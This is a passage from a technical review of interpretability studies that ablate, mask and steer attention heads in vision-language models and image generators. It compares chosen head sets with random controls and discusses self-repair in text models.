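For a second comparison, they removed an equal number of heads that had ranked highly for finding natural images in long inputs. The table gives the additional drop in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: shared heads | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B: image-retrieval heads | SALMONN Pro 4B: shared heads | SALMONN Pro 4B: image-retrieval heads |
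|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLongBench-Doc (long documents) | 5.8 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| CV-Bench (visual and spatial perception) | 16.3 | 5.7 | 14.8 | 6.8 |
| MMStar (mixed visual questions) | 12.2 | 2.8 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| CountBenchQA (counting) | 9.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | −5.2 |
| MMMU (exam questions) | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 2.2 |
| MMMU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 8.2 | 4.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 22.3 | 2.5 | 12.2 | 2.2 |
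| MathVision (visual mathematics) | 8.2 | 3.0 | 18.8 | 2.3 |

Removing the shared heads lowered scores more than removing random heads on all eight benchmarks in both models, and the difference was statistically significant on four benchmarks in each model. The additional drop averaged 10.8 points in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and 9.1 in SALMONN Pro 4B, compared with 4.1 and 1.3 for the image-retrieval heads. Disruption to particular layers cannot explain the difference, because the random heads came from the same layers as the shared heads.

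The damage extends well beyond finding a hidden number, but the benchmarks may involve a similar search. To answer a question about a chart, for example, the model must find the relevant value. These heads may therefore do one job that many tasks need, in which case removing them would have wide effects without disturbing unrelated processes. Testing short text-only problems, which involve little search, would help show whether the removal also disturbs unrelated processes. Wang and colleagues don't report how the remaining heads attended after the removal, so the benchmark results don't show whether later attention changed.

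Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, add that a head's attention only partly indicates its importance. They gave four InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL models several images in one prompt and asked for the best caption for the image containing, for example, a zebra. They called a head a pointer if it attended most to the correct image, and a writer if a small model trained on the head's output could identify that image.

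Many heads meet only one of these criteria. In each model, 35 to 47 of the top 100 pointers were also among the top 100 writers, compared with about nine expected by chance among 1,152 heads. When Park and colleagues removed heads by group, those that met both criteria mattered most for ordinary questions about several images. The effects of removing heads that met only one criterion differed less consistently from those of removing random heads.

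*Process then Retrieve* and Wang and colleagues both selected heads by attention alone, so their sets may include heads that attend to the right place but pass on little useful information. If removing such a set has little effect on a task, that is weak evidence that retrieval in general doesn't matter for the task.

### Do mathematics heads leave vision intact?

Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2025) claim a much more selective effect in *Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models*. They divided 1,409 questions about images into smaller steps and labelled each step with one of eight functions, such as recognising objects, recalling facts or doing mathematics. For every head, they trained a small classifier to identify the function the model was performing from the head's output. They treated the 10% of heads whose classifiers were most accurate for a function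 as the heads for that function, and suppressed them by multiplying their output by a factor such as 0.001.

In six models, suppressing these heads usually harmed the matching function more than suppressing the same number of random heads. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the judge model's score for mathematics was 66% after random removal and 0% after removal of the mathematics heads. But in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, mathematics accuracy was nearly the same after the two removals (72.9% and 72.6%) on a measure that compares the answer's text with the original.

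Jiang, Ma and colleagues report that suppressing mathematics heads caused arithmetic errors but left visual perception largely intact. The published support for this claim is a single worked example, in which the model had to say how many purple cylinders an image would contain after six more were added. The intact model listed three cylinders and answered nine. With the mathematics heads suppressed, it still listed three, but then wrote that there were two and answered eight. This looks like an arithmetic error with visual perception intact, but the model's description of the second cylinder also changed slightly, from medium-sized to small.

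In a broader test in the same study, suppressing heads for the matching function caused larger drops than suppressing heads for a different one. This supports some specialisation, but a head that matters more for one function can still matter for others. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 18% of the selected heads were in the sets for more than one function.

The effects on complete questions varied greatly between models. The researchers suppressed mathematics heads on Clevr-Math, which asks for simple arithmetic about pictured objects. On OK-VQA, which combines images with general knowledge, they suppressed heads for recognising objects and scenes.

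| Model | Clevr-Math, mathematics heads suppressed | OK-VQA, object and scene heads suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 94% → 0% | 54% → 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70% → 59% | 55% → 55% |
| InternVL3-2B | 20% → 29% | 46% → 44% |
| InternVL3-8B | 93% → 13% | 51% → 53% |
| Gemma-3n-E2B | 14% → 14% | 21% → 18% |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 14% → 13% | 20% → 21% |

The paper describes a significant drop across all models, but these figures show large drops in only three of twelve cases. A score of 0% may also mean that the model failed to answer at all. In one published example, after the researchers suppressed heads for understanding language, the model repeated the prompt's placeholder, "Your answer here". That response would be scored as a failure of whichever function the question was testing.

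Another experiment suggests that suppressing heads can have wide effects. The researchers suppressed the heads for an early function and measured accuracy on later steps that Qwen2.5-VL-3B had originally answered correctly, so the baseline was 100%.

| Heads suppressed | Mathematics | Decision-making | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling visual knowledge | 50% | 55% | 54% |
| Recalling language knowledge | 17% | 56% | 65% |
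| Understanding text | 22% | 58% | 52% |
| Basic visual features | 27% | 73% | 59% |
| Objects and scenes | 34% | 64% | 54% |

Suppressing either set of visual heads reduced mathematics accuracy by about 70 points. Mathematics about a picture depends on perception, but this doesn't rule out selectivity in the other direction, because a model may not need mathematics to perceive a picture.

These drops can't be attributed to internal changes alone, because the model's answer to each step became part of the prompt for the next. An early mistake could cause an error in a later step even if the heads for that step worked normally. Supplying the correct earlier answers while suppressing the same heads would remove this influence. The researchers also excluded answers that the removal might have corrected, so the scoring counts only those it broke. The comparison includes no random heads.

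### Heads with opposite effects

A small change in score can also hide strong effects that cancel out. Jiang, Wu and colleagues found such effects in their study of false claims about objects. They scored each head by its influence on one quantity:

advantage of the false answer = log p(false answer) − log p(true answer)

If patching in a head's output from a neutral question lowered this advantage, the head had been pushing the model towards the false answer; if patching raised the advantage, the head had been pushing the model away from that answer.

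In all five models, zeroing the driving heads reduced false answers and zeroing the resisting heads increased them. Zeroing both groups gave a rate of false answers between those two results, often close to or above the original rate. If zeroing one group lowers the rate by 20 points and zeroing the other raises it by 20, zeroing both might leave it unchanged, even though each group has a strong effect.

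The resisting heads had a large effect because a few of them were especially important. On average, the scores of all driving heads added up to 1.51 times the total for all resisting heads. But the top five heads accounted for 27.2% of the resisting total and only 14.0% of the driving total. If the resisting total is 1, the top five resisting heads contribute about 0.27 and the top five driving heads about 0.21, so removing the same number of top heads from each group can take away more resistance than drive.

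The number of heads removed may explain part of the result. The joint removal zeroed 30 heads of each kind. The driving sets for the two Qwen models were also that size, but those for InternVL3-8B, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and LLaVA-7B contained 47, 50 and 64 heads. In these three models, the joint removal would have left some driving heads in place, which could also have kept the rate of false answers higher.

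The researchers selected the driving heads using false claims about objects, but removing these heads also reduced errors caused by false claims about attributes, such as colour, and about relations between objects. They also built a version of the intervention that removes the heads only when a classifier detects a conflict, and measured its accuracy on matching questions with no false claim.

| Model | False object answers, points | False attribute answers, points | False relation answers, points | Accuracy without conflict, conditional removal, points |
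|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −6.3 | −6.9 | −9.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | −4.6 | −11.3 | −3.2 | −0.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | −26.2 | −25.8 | −18.1 | −4.7 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | −22.0 | −32.4 | −19.9 | −1.9 |
| LLaVA-7B | −20.2 | −17.0 | −12.9 | −6.5 |

The effects on attributes and relations suggest that the heads promote false premises more generally. The last column is a clearer sign of harm outside the target, and it probably understates the effect of permanent removal, because on questions without a conflict the conditional version removes heads only when the classifier wrongly detects one. If that happened on 20% of LLaVA-7B's questions, for example, a 6.5-point fall would mean that about a third of those answers changed from right to wrong.

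Jiang, Wu and colleagues used the same number of heads in their random control but drew them from all layers, while the driving heads are mainly in the middle and deep layers. Depth alone is less likely to explain the result, however, because driving and resisting heads have opposite effects even though both groups are in those layers.

### Removing heads from image generators

Removing heads also affects models that generate images from text. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied heads that focus heavily on sink tokens, rather than heads chosen for a particular task. Sink tokens draw much attention but appear to carry little content. The researchers tested two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, which start from noise and refine the whole image over 28 steps, and Infinity-2B, which generates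 an image from coarse to fine.

Only about 3–5% of heads in each model focused strongly on sinks. Removing the highest-ranking ones changed image-quality and prompt-matching scores more, on average, than removing random heads or heads with little sink attention. But in the diffusion models, some interventions on the sink tokens themselves had little effect, such as reducing a sink's attention scores or replacing the content that heads copy from it with zeros. Li and colleagues therefore distinguish between where attention collects and which parts of the model matter for the image. A head that places most of its attention on a sink may still copy something important from elsewhere.

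In the diffusion models, a removal can spread from one denoising step to the next, much as a changed word affects the rest of an answer. The most sink-focused heads also lie at different depths, which makes the size of the final change hard to compare across models. Z-Image has one in layer 2, while FLUX.1's are mostly in layers 39 to 47.

### Why the results differ

Wang and colleagues removed 14 of Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's 784 heads, while Jiang, Ma and colleagues suppressed a tenth of the heads in each model, or about 58 of 576 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A larger set is more likely to include heads that other tasks need, so a comparison of selectivity should use sets of the same size.

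How important a head appears can depend on the value that replaces its output. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the score on language knowledge was 57% when the outputs of the heads for that function were set close to zero, but only 10% when they were set to their average during a different function. For mathematics heads, the near-zero outputs gave the lower score, 2% compared with 37% for the averages. Jiang, Wu and colleagues used zeros because averages made their models' generated text unstable, whereas the study of prompt-copying heads used averages with little loss on general benchmarks.

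The comparison heads also varied, ranging from heads already known to be unimportant to random heads matched by layer. Even removing random heads can have an effect. On CountBenchQA, SALMONN Pro 4B scored 5.2 points higher with its image-retrieval heads removed than with random heads removed, so either removing the random heads hurt performance or removing the retrieval heads improved it.

Finally, some non-target tasks are much closer to the target than others. Locating an object may require recognising it, and a chart question may require retrieval. A mathematics head could be unnecessary for describing a picture but essential for counting the objects in it. Tests on unrelated tasks, with the same heads and controls, would show whether a removal is selective or whether the chosen benchmarks don't depend on those heads.

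| Study | Heads removed | Internal measurement | Change on other tasks | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Process then Retrieve* | 5, 10 or 20 vision heads in PaliGemma-3B | Heatmaps showed more diffuse attention after removal | Caption accuracy fell from 83% to 66%; question answering stayed between 68% and 72% | None described |
| Schaumlöffel and colleagues | Increasing shares of naming or localisation heads in three models | Effect of patching each head, before removal | Removing naming heads damaged localisation | Heads with little measured importance |
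| Wang and colleagues | 14 or 10 shared retrieval heads in two models | Attention from question to answer, before removal | Greater harm than random removal on all eight benchmarks, significant on four per model | Random heads matched by number and layer; image-retrieval heads |
| Park and colleagues | Pointer heads, writer heads or both in four models | Attention and content of head outputs, before removal | Heads meeting both criteria mattered most for questions about several images | Random heads |
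| Jiang, Ma and colleagues | Top 10% of heads for each function in six models | Function readable from each head's output, before removal | Later steps fell by 27–83 points in one model; perception survived in one mathematics example | Equal number of random heads in the main test; none for later steps |
| Jiang, Wu and colleagues | 30 to 64 driving heads in five models | Effect of patching each head, before removal | Fewer false attribute and relation answers; conditional removal cost up to 6.5 points without conflict | Equal number of random heads, five draws |
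| Li and colleagues | Sink-focused heads in three image generators | Concentration of attention, before removal | Larger average changes in image scores than after comparison removals | Random heads or heads with little sink attention |

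## Does steering a few heads act through those heads in particular?

Steering keeps a head in the model but changes what it does, either by forcing it to attend to a chosen part of the input or by multiplying its output. If steering a few heads changes the answer as intended, those heads seem to control the behaviour. Researchers can check this by steering other heads in the same way. Several studies report that steering chosen heads gives precise control, while steering random heads has weak effects. But the study that tested the largest number of random sets found that none of its chosen sets stood out from the random ones.

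### Making a model describe a chosen panel

Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads in Qwen3-VL-8B that attend to whichever part of an image the model is describing. They showed the model comic strips with six panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. For every head, they recorded the attention from the last token of the prompt and calculated:

gaze score = (1/6) Σₖ A(k, k)

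Here A(k, j) is the share of the head's attention that goes to panel j when the question is about panel k, averaged over 500 strips. A head scores highly only if it attends strongly to the image and its attention shifts to whichever panel the question is about. The researchers called the 100 highest-scoring of the model's 1,152 heads gaze heads. Most are in layers 20 to 28. When the model described a strip freely, the attention of these heads moved through the panels in step with the text.

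Gandikota and Bau steered the heads by adding a large positive number to the match scores of one panel's tokens and a large negative number to those of the other panels. They then asked the model about the main event in the strip, and a second model judged which panel the answer described. The answer matched the chosen panel in 83.1% of cases, compared with 14.6% when they steered 100 random heads from layers 20 to 35. Steering every head gave 0.9% because the output became incoherent.

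Steering also worked while the model was writing. When the researchers switched the target every 50 tokens, 71.1% of the text segments described the scheduled panel, compared with 16.4% for random heads. When they steered the gaze heads towards an object in a photograph, the model named it in 76.5% of cases, compared with 25.9% for random heads.

How the heads were chosen mattered most when only a few were steered. Gandikota and Bau applied the same steering to heads chosen by two older criteria, either for a large amount of image attention or for image attention concentrated in one place.

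| Heads steered | Gaze heads | Heads with most image attention | Heads with concentrated attention | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45.3% | 10.0% | 24.3% | 9.8% |
| 50 | 63.2% | 36.2% | 41.7% | 15.7% |
| 100 | 83.1% | 69.0% | 60.2% | 14.6% |
| 200 | 73.0% | 58.2% | 58.8% | 13.5% |

The ten heads with the most image attention include none of the top ten gaze heads, and they steered no better than random heads. The top 100 heads by each measure have 43 in common, which may explain much of the 69.0%. Patching provides independent evidence that gaze heads form a real group. Gandikota and colleagues used it to find 32 heads that read a chosen panel, and 23 of them were among the top 100 gaze heads, while none of their 16 language heads were.

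The random control is less secure than the 14.6% result makes it look. When the researchers drew the random heads from all heads with below-median gaze scores, the steered answers matched the target in 38.6% of cases. In InternVL3.5-8B, random heads did better than gaze heads when the researchers steered 10, 25 or 50 heads (40.7% against 36.0% at 50). Gaze heads were clearly ahead only in larger sets (62.7% against 31.0% at 140).

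The 16.7% rate for guessing one panel in six is also a poor baseline, because an answer counted as a miss if it was incoherent or almost identical to the unsteered one. Steering random heads that had no effect would therefore score near zero, so a score of 14.6% could include some real steering.

The method also takes a head's attention away from text. Gandikota and Bau say that it leaves attention to text untouched, which is true of the match scores but not of the resulting weights. They added 10,000 to the target panel's scores, and the softmax then gives that panel practically all of the head's attention, including the part that would have gone to text. Adding only 10 still redirected 79.8% of answers, but it would also take nearly all the attention away from text in most heads. Adding 1 redirected 33.2%, compared with 4.5% for random heads.

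### Adding and removing kinds of words

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Head Pursuit*, chose heads by what they write rather than where they attend. A language model has a vector for each word or word piece in its vocabulary, which it uses to score that token as the next one. The researchers took the vectors for words related to one concept, such as colours, and tested how well they could reconstruct each head's output from them:

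H ≈ WD

Each row of H is the head's output on one example, each row of D is a word vector, and W contains the weights given to the word vectors. An algorithm picks the word vector that best matches the part of H not yet explained, recalculates the weights and repeats, usually 50 times. The heads whose outputs vary mostly along the concept's word vectors rank highest.

In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, reversing the sign of the outputs of the top 16 heads for colours, sentiments or quantities almost eliminated words for that concept from image captions. For example, "A small dachshund wearing a pink sweater" became "A small dachshund wearing a sweater". The captions kept more than 80% of their original score for similarity to human captions. Multiplying the outputs of 32 heads by five increased the number of concept words by more than 60%.

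Basile and colleagues used a stronger random control than the gaze study did. They drew ten random sets of heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the chosen set but none in common with it. In image classification, reversing 32 chosen heads greatly reduced accuracy on all six datasets, while reversing random heads reduced it much less or not at all.

But reversing heads chosen for reading handwritten digits or house numbers also harmed another task, the recognition of traffic signs. This spread was predictable, because many traffic signs contain numerals.

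The method also makes it plausible that these heads affect the answer directly. A head whose output resembles the vectors for colour words can raise the scores of those words without relying on later heads. But Basile and colleagues note that reversing a head also changes what later layers receive, and their experiments don't separate the direct effect from the effect through later layers.

### Scaling one head

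Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, steered only one head at a time. They gave Qwen2.5-VL pictures with false captions, such as a dog captioned as a cat, and asked the model what was in either the picture or the caption. They multiplied the head's output at the last token of the prompt by numbers from −10 to 10.

They found three kinds of head. Amplifying a router head makes the model favour whichever source the question asks about. Amplifying an image promotion head makes it favour the picture regardless of the question, and amplifying a caption promotion head makes it favour the caption.

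They also measured how strongly the picture and the caption stood out in the model's vectors. They clustered the vectors and scored how well the clusters matched the picture labels and the caption labels, using a measure called V-measure. The gap is the V-measure for the requested source minus the V-measure for the other, so a positive gap means the requested source organises the vectors more strongly. The table shows the results of multiplying one head of each kind by 10.

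| Dataset and question | Measure | No change | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, picture | Accuracy | 91.7% | 95.2% | 96.3% | 73.5% |
| Pascal VOC, picture | Gap | 0.567 | 0.771 | 0.684 | 0.174 |
| Pascal VOC, caption | Accuracy | 86.0% | 92.3% | 55.0% | 96.3% |
| Pascal VOC, caption | Gap | 0.502 | 0.624 | 0.227 | 0.747 |
| CIFAR-10, picture | Accuracy | 34.5% | 44.5% | 47.5% | 24.8% |
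| CIFAR-10, picture | Gap | −0.185 | −0.033 | −0.016 | −0.348 |

The table includes no comparison with a randomly chosen head multiplied by 10. The opposite effects of the image and caption heads partly make up for this, because general disruption would not improve reports of the picture in one case and of the caption in the other. The researchers also chose the heads on Pascal VOC and found similar effects on other datasets. However, the vectors and behaviour did not match perfectly. For captions about the colour of birds, amplifying the router head raised the gap by 0.046 but lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

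These results show that one head can have a large effect on the model's vectors, but not that later heads changed their outputs in response. The three heads are in layers 11, 19 and 13. Hua and colleagues used vectors from the last layer to compare V-measure with accuracy across models, but don't specify a layer for the gaps after steering. If these also come from the last layer, many later heads could have changed. But multiplying a head's output by 10 adds nine extra copies to the residual stream, and these could rearrange the clusters even if every later component's output stayed the same. Holding the later components at their original outputs would separate the two explanations.

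### Twelve sets of heads against random sets

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, tested whether chosen heads are special by comparing them with many random sets. They worked with Qwen3-VL-8B and ranked its heads by their attention to the relevant part of an image. They varied three choices in this ranking:

- The question either gave a position ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck.").
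- They measured attention from the last token of the prompt, the tokens of the question or the tokens of the generated answer.
- The images were strips of comic panels or strips of photographs.

The researchers took the top 100 heads from each of the twelve resulting rankings. The ranking that uses positions, the last token and comics defines gaze heads. Two halves of the same data produced sets that shared 96 to 99 heads. The median overlap was 84 heads when the kind of image changed, 55 when the question changed, and 49 when the tokens that supplied the attention changed. Which heads such a search finds therefore depends heavily on how researchers measure attention.

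For the steering test, Kadir and Sonntag arranged four photographs in a two-by-two grid, with each answer option from A to D corresponding to one cell. They steered the heads towards a cell in the same way as Gandikota and Bau, with a push (β) of 10,000. They then compared the probability of the correct letter when the heads pointed to the correct cell and when they pointed to a wrong one:

steering score = average of [P(correct letter, heads on correct cell) − P(correct letter, heads on wrong cell)]

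For example, if the probability is 0.7 in the first case and 0.4 in the second, the score is 0.3. The subtraction removes any effect that doesn't depend on where the heads attend, such as general disruption or a preference for one letter. Reading the probabilities directly also avoids using a second model to judge the answers.

For each chosen set, they drew 20 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The table gives the steering score of the chosen heads, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

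| Question and source of attention | Found on comics | Found on photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Position, last token | −0.003 (−0.039) | 0.159 (0.092) |
| Position, answer tokens | 0.033 (−0.079) | 0.073 (0.025) |
| Position, question tokens | 0.139 (0.061) | 0.169 (−0.056) |
| Object, last token | −0.303 (0.303) | −0.132 (0.257) |
| Object, answer tokens | 0.078 (0.173) | 0.102 (0.084) |
| Object, question tokens | 0.173 (−0.086) | 0.148 (0.147) |

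No chosen set scored higher than all its random sets. The closest was the set found on comics from object questions and question tokens, which two of its 20 random sets matched or beat. Across all twelve rankings, the chosen sets averaged 0.05 and the random sets 0.07.

Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a researcher who drew only one could conclude that the chosen heads were far better or far worse than random heads. Kadir and Sonntag point out that Gandikota and Bau's main control was a single draw. Random sets from layers 20 to 35 stayed below 16% at every size Gandikota and Bau tried on Qwen3-VL-8B, which suggests less variation on the comic-strip task. But the 38.6% from another pool of heads shows that the variation isn't negligible there either.

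Kadir and Sonntag repeated the test on a grid where all four options named something in the image, so that the choice between them depended on steering. For each ranking, they compared the chosen sets of heads with 100 random sets, and the chosen sets again didn't stand out.

These results don't show that random heads could reproduce the 83.1% from the comic strips, because the heads chosen by the gaze ranking failed to steer the model in the letter test, where they scored close to zero. Describing a panel requires reading its content, while choosing a letter also requires matching that content to the options in the text. Heads that put all their attention on one cell can't attend to those options, which may be why strong steering works worse for letters. Running the comic-strip test with many random sets of heads, matched by layer, would show how much the original result depends on the gaze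 heads in particular.

### What masking picked out

Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the model needs the heads. They blocked a set of heads from attending to any image token and asked which of four objects was in a photograph. As a control, they used a photograph that showed none of the four:

masking score = (drop in P(correct letter) with the right photograph) − (drop in P(correct letter) with the unrelated photograph)

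In this test, all four sets of heads found from question tokens scored higher than every random set drawn for comparison, but none of the four found from the last token did. The two found from object questions and question tokens scored 0.116 on comics and 0.126 on photographs, 17 to 19 standard deviations above the random average. Each of these was compared with 250 random sets, and the other two with 20. The averages for the random sets were all within 0.004 of zero.

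The effect is smaller than the number of standard deviations suggests, because random sets differed so little from one another. In an independent repeat of the test, masking the set with the largest effect lowered the average probability of the correct letter from 0.995 to 0.883. The model still answered correctly most of the time, presumably because other heads supplied the information it needed. Hiding only the relevant cell of a grid from the heads had a larger effect. For sets found from question or answer tokens, this caused 25–53% of the loss that greying out the cell itself caused, but for sets found from the last token it caused at most 1%.

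General damage doesn't explain the masking results, because masking whole layers, or up to 400 random heads, gave scores of at most 0.025. A strong preference for images doesn't explain them either, since masking the 100 heads with the most image attention gave a score of −0.002.

The effect's location fits earlier findings about the route through the question tokens. For the set found on photographs, blocking the heads only at the question and answer options had an effect of 0.140, about the same as blocking them everywhere, while blocking them only at the last token had an effect of 0.000. This explains why heads found from the last token appeared unnecessary, at least for a task with a one-letter answer. Gaze heads may still be necessary when the model writes a long description, where they follow the text most closely.

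The result for object questions and question tokens also held in two other models, with lower scores of 0.054 in Qwen3-VL-4B and 0.029 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

### Why random heads can steer

One possible explanation is that strongly steering any hundred heads affects the whole network. The steering makes about 9% of the model's heads copy information from one cell at nearly every later position. Unsteered heads then read the altered vectors and may pass the change on. This is an inference, because neither Gandikota and Bau nor Kadir and Sonntag measured how attention changed in the unsteered heads.

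However, if any hundred heads were enough to move the answer towards the chosen cell, most random sets should have clearly positive scores. Half of the averages in the table are below 0.08, and four are negative. Some random sets steer the answer strongly towards the chosen cell, while others push it away. A general disturbance of the network may contribute to these effects, but it doesn't explain which way the answer moves.

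Another explanation is that the choice of heads matters a great deal, but ranking them by attention doesn't identify the right ones. Random sets with the same number of heads in every layer differed by up to 1.1 in their steering scores. With 400 test items, the margin of error for the chosen sets was about 0.02 to 0.04, so chance variation between items is unlikely to explain such a range. A few influential heads could be responsible, but image attention didn't predict the random sets' scores, so it doesn't show which heads they are. Steering the heads of a high-scoring random set in smaller groups would show whether a few of them produce most of the effect.

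The strength of the push may also hide differences between heads. On average, the chosen heads gave 17–24% of their attention to the image, compared with 4–6% for the random heads. Suppose one head gives the image 20% of its attention and another gives it 5%, and both spread that attention evenly over four cells. The table shows how much attention each head would give the chosen cell.

| Push (β) | Head with 20% on the image | Head with 5% on the image |
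|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% |
| 3 | 55% | 21% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.7% |

With a push of 3, the two heads' attention still differs substantially. With a push of 10, both attend almost entirely to the same place, wherever they attended before. They may still copy different information from it, because their value and output matrices differ.

A small pilot by Kadir and Sonntag fits this explanation. They steered four of the chosen sets at several strengths and compared each with five random sets. At β = 3, the set found from object questions scored 0.869, compared with an average of −0.103 for its random sets, and the set found from question tokens scored 0.789, compared with 0.204. The gaze ranking on comics scored 0.308, compared with −0.134. These three sets each beat all five of their random sets, but the gaze ranking on photographs did not, scoring 0.027 against an average of 0.072. At β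 = 10, the two highest scores had fallen to 0.317 and 0.396.

Beating five random sets is weak evidence, since a set no better than the others would still come first one time in six. But the differences are large, and the same three sets lost their advantage at the strength used in the main experiment. So quite possibly, steering acts through particular heads only at low strength. Repeating the pilot with 100 random sets, while recording attention in the unsteered heads, would test both this and the idea that strong steering affects the whole network.

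### Side effects in text-only models

Steering heads also has effects beyond its target in text-only models. Basile and colleagues reversed heads in Mistral-7B that they had chosen for producing country names. Reversing eight heads, 0.8% of the total, made the model noticeably worse at questions whose answer is a country. Its performance on other questions also declined, though more gradually. The researchers expected some of this decline because many of those questions are also about places or nations. Reversing random heads made no significant difference.

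They reversed a different set of heads to reduce offensive language. The table gives the number of toxic replies relative to the unaltered model, which scores 1.

| Heads reversed | RealToxicityPrompts: chosen | RealToxicityPrompts: random | TET: chosen | TET: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 0.49 | 0.95 |

The figures for random heads are medians over ten sets. Here the chosen heads clearly did better than random ones, although reversing 32 random heads increased toxic replies by 13% on one of the two datasets. Reversing a head's output is a much milder change than forcing all its attention onto one place, and the researchers chose these heads by their outputs. Either difference could explain why random heads had less influence here than in Kadir and Sonntag's test.

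*Don't Lose Focus* links disrupted attention to worse performance. But when Cheng and colleagues froze all attention scores, refusal steering kept most of its effect, so steering does not necessarily act through attention.

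## Does the rest of the model compensate for missing heads?

In text-only models, later components often offset part of a removed head's contribution, which reduces the effect on the output. This may also happen in vision-language models, where removing one head often barely changes an answer that depends heavily on a group of heads. Other explanations fit that pattern, and researchers have rarely tested the competing explanations against each other.

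### Measuring self-repair

Rushing and Nanda measure self-repair using the change in the correct word's score and the change in the head's direct effect, which is what the head itself adds to that score.

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect

In Rushing and Nanda's earlier example, removing a head that contributed 0.5 lowered the score by only 0.2, so self-repair is 0.3. If the head was helping and self-repair is negative, later components did worse without it, which they call downstream breakage.

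The formula works best for heads that write directly to the answer. A head that carries image information into LLaVA's question tokens has no direct effect on the answer, so the formula can miss compensation for its removal. For example, removing such a head might lower the score by 3 if the other heads didn't change, but they supply some of the same information, so the score falls by only 1. The formula gives −1, which looks like breakage even though the other heads offset two-thirds of the loss.

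### How much text-only models repair

McGrath and colleagues named this compensation the Hydra effect. They removed whole attention layers from a 32-layer Chinchilla model as it completed factual statements. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more to the predicted word, while the other later attention layers hardly changed. Across all their prompts, later components restored about 70% of the lost score when they removed a layer from the middle of the network.

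Attention layers did more of the compensating when the removed layer was early, and MLPs did more when it was late. When attention layer 23 was removed, almost all of the response came from MLPs. Studies that record only attention would miss this compensation.

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary text instead of factual prompts. In several model families, they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens, from almost none to so much that the score rose after the removal. Researchers therefore can't correct an ablation result by assuming a fixed rate of repair.

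### Why the output changes less than expected

Part of the offset comes from normalisation, which needs no response from any later head or MLP. Write σ and σ′ for the scale that divides the final vector before and after the removal. With all later components held fixed, Rushing and Nanda show that

change in score = (σ/σ′ − 1) × original score + (σ/σ′) × change in direct effect

If the original score is 12, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and σ/σ′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so rescaling offsets almost half of the 0.5 loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers, but they treat this figure as a rough guide.

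Compensation also occurs because some later components normally offset part of the head's effect. Suppose a head adds 1 to a word's score, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Removing the head also stops the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons can have a large effect. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the last MLP offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined.

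Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this kind of opposition explains self-repair more generally. They asked four text models to judge statements as true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of only deleting the signal in these neurons, they changed its strength, λ. At λ = 1 the neurons have their normal values, at λ = −1 they have their values for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and at λ = 0 they are halfway between. Within this range, a later component's contribution to the verdict was close to a straight line:

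contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the altered signal, and γ is the component's fixed response to that signal. If γ is negative, the component's contribution rises as the signal weakens. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight.

Of 81 later components, mostly neurons, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the components' contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well, which is evidence against a backup that stays off until the signal disappears.

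This may also explain why some components look dormant. If own = 1 and γ = −1, a component contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when λ = 0. It appears to switch on, although its response to the signal has not changed.

The result needs testing on other behaviours. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 components because they raise or lower the scores of words related to truth, so counterweights may be less common for other behaviours. They also found that normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, which was the change in particular later components. The 30% estimate is for the share of a head's direct effect that rescaling offsets, so the two figures don't directly conflict.

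It's less clear why training produces self-repair. Researchers once suspected dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model trained without it. They suggest that training might occasionally break components, which would favour models that can work without them. Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that each layer refines the model's current guess, so a later head can do what an earlier one hasn't. Their evidence is preliminary, and they note that the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of some basic heads.

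Fine-tuning can also change the amount of repair. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) found that self-repair of one head in a text model increased as the model trained further on the task. Many vision-language models are built by training a text model further, so repair rates measured in the original text model may not apply to them.

### Redundancy and active compensation

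In active compensation, a later component changes its output after a head is removed. In redundancy, several heads were already doing the same job, so the others can continue doing it. Removing one head can also have a small effect without either, if many heads each make a small, separate contribution.

The table shows invented scores for a correct answer that depends on two heads, A and B, with B in a later layer.

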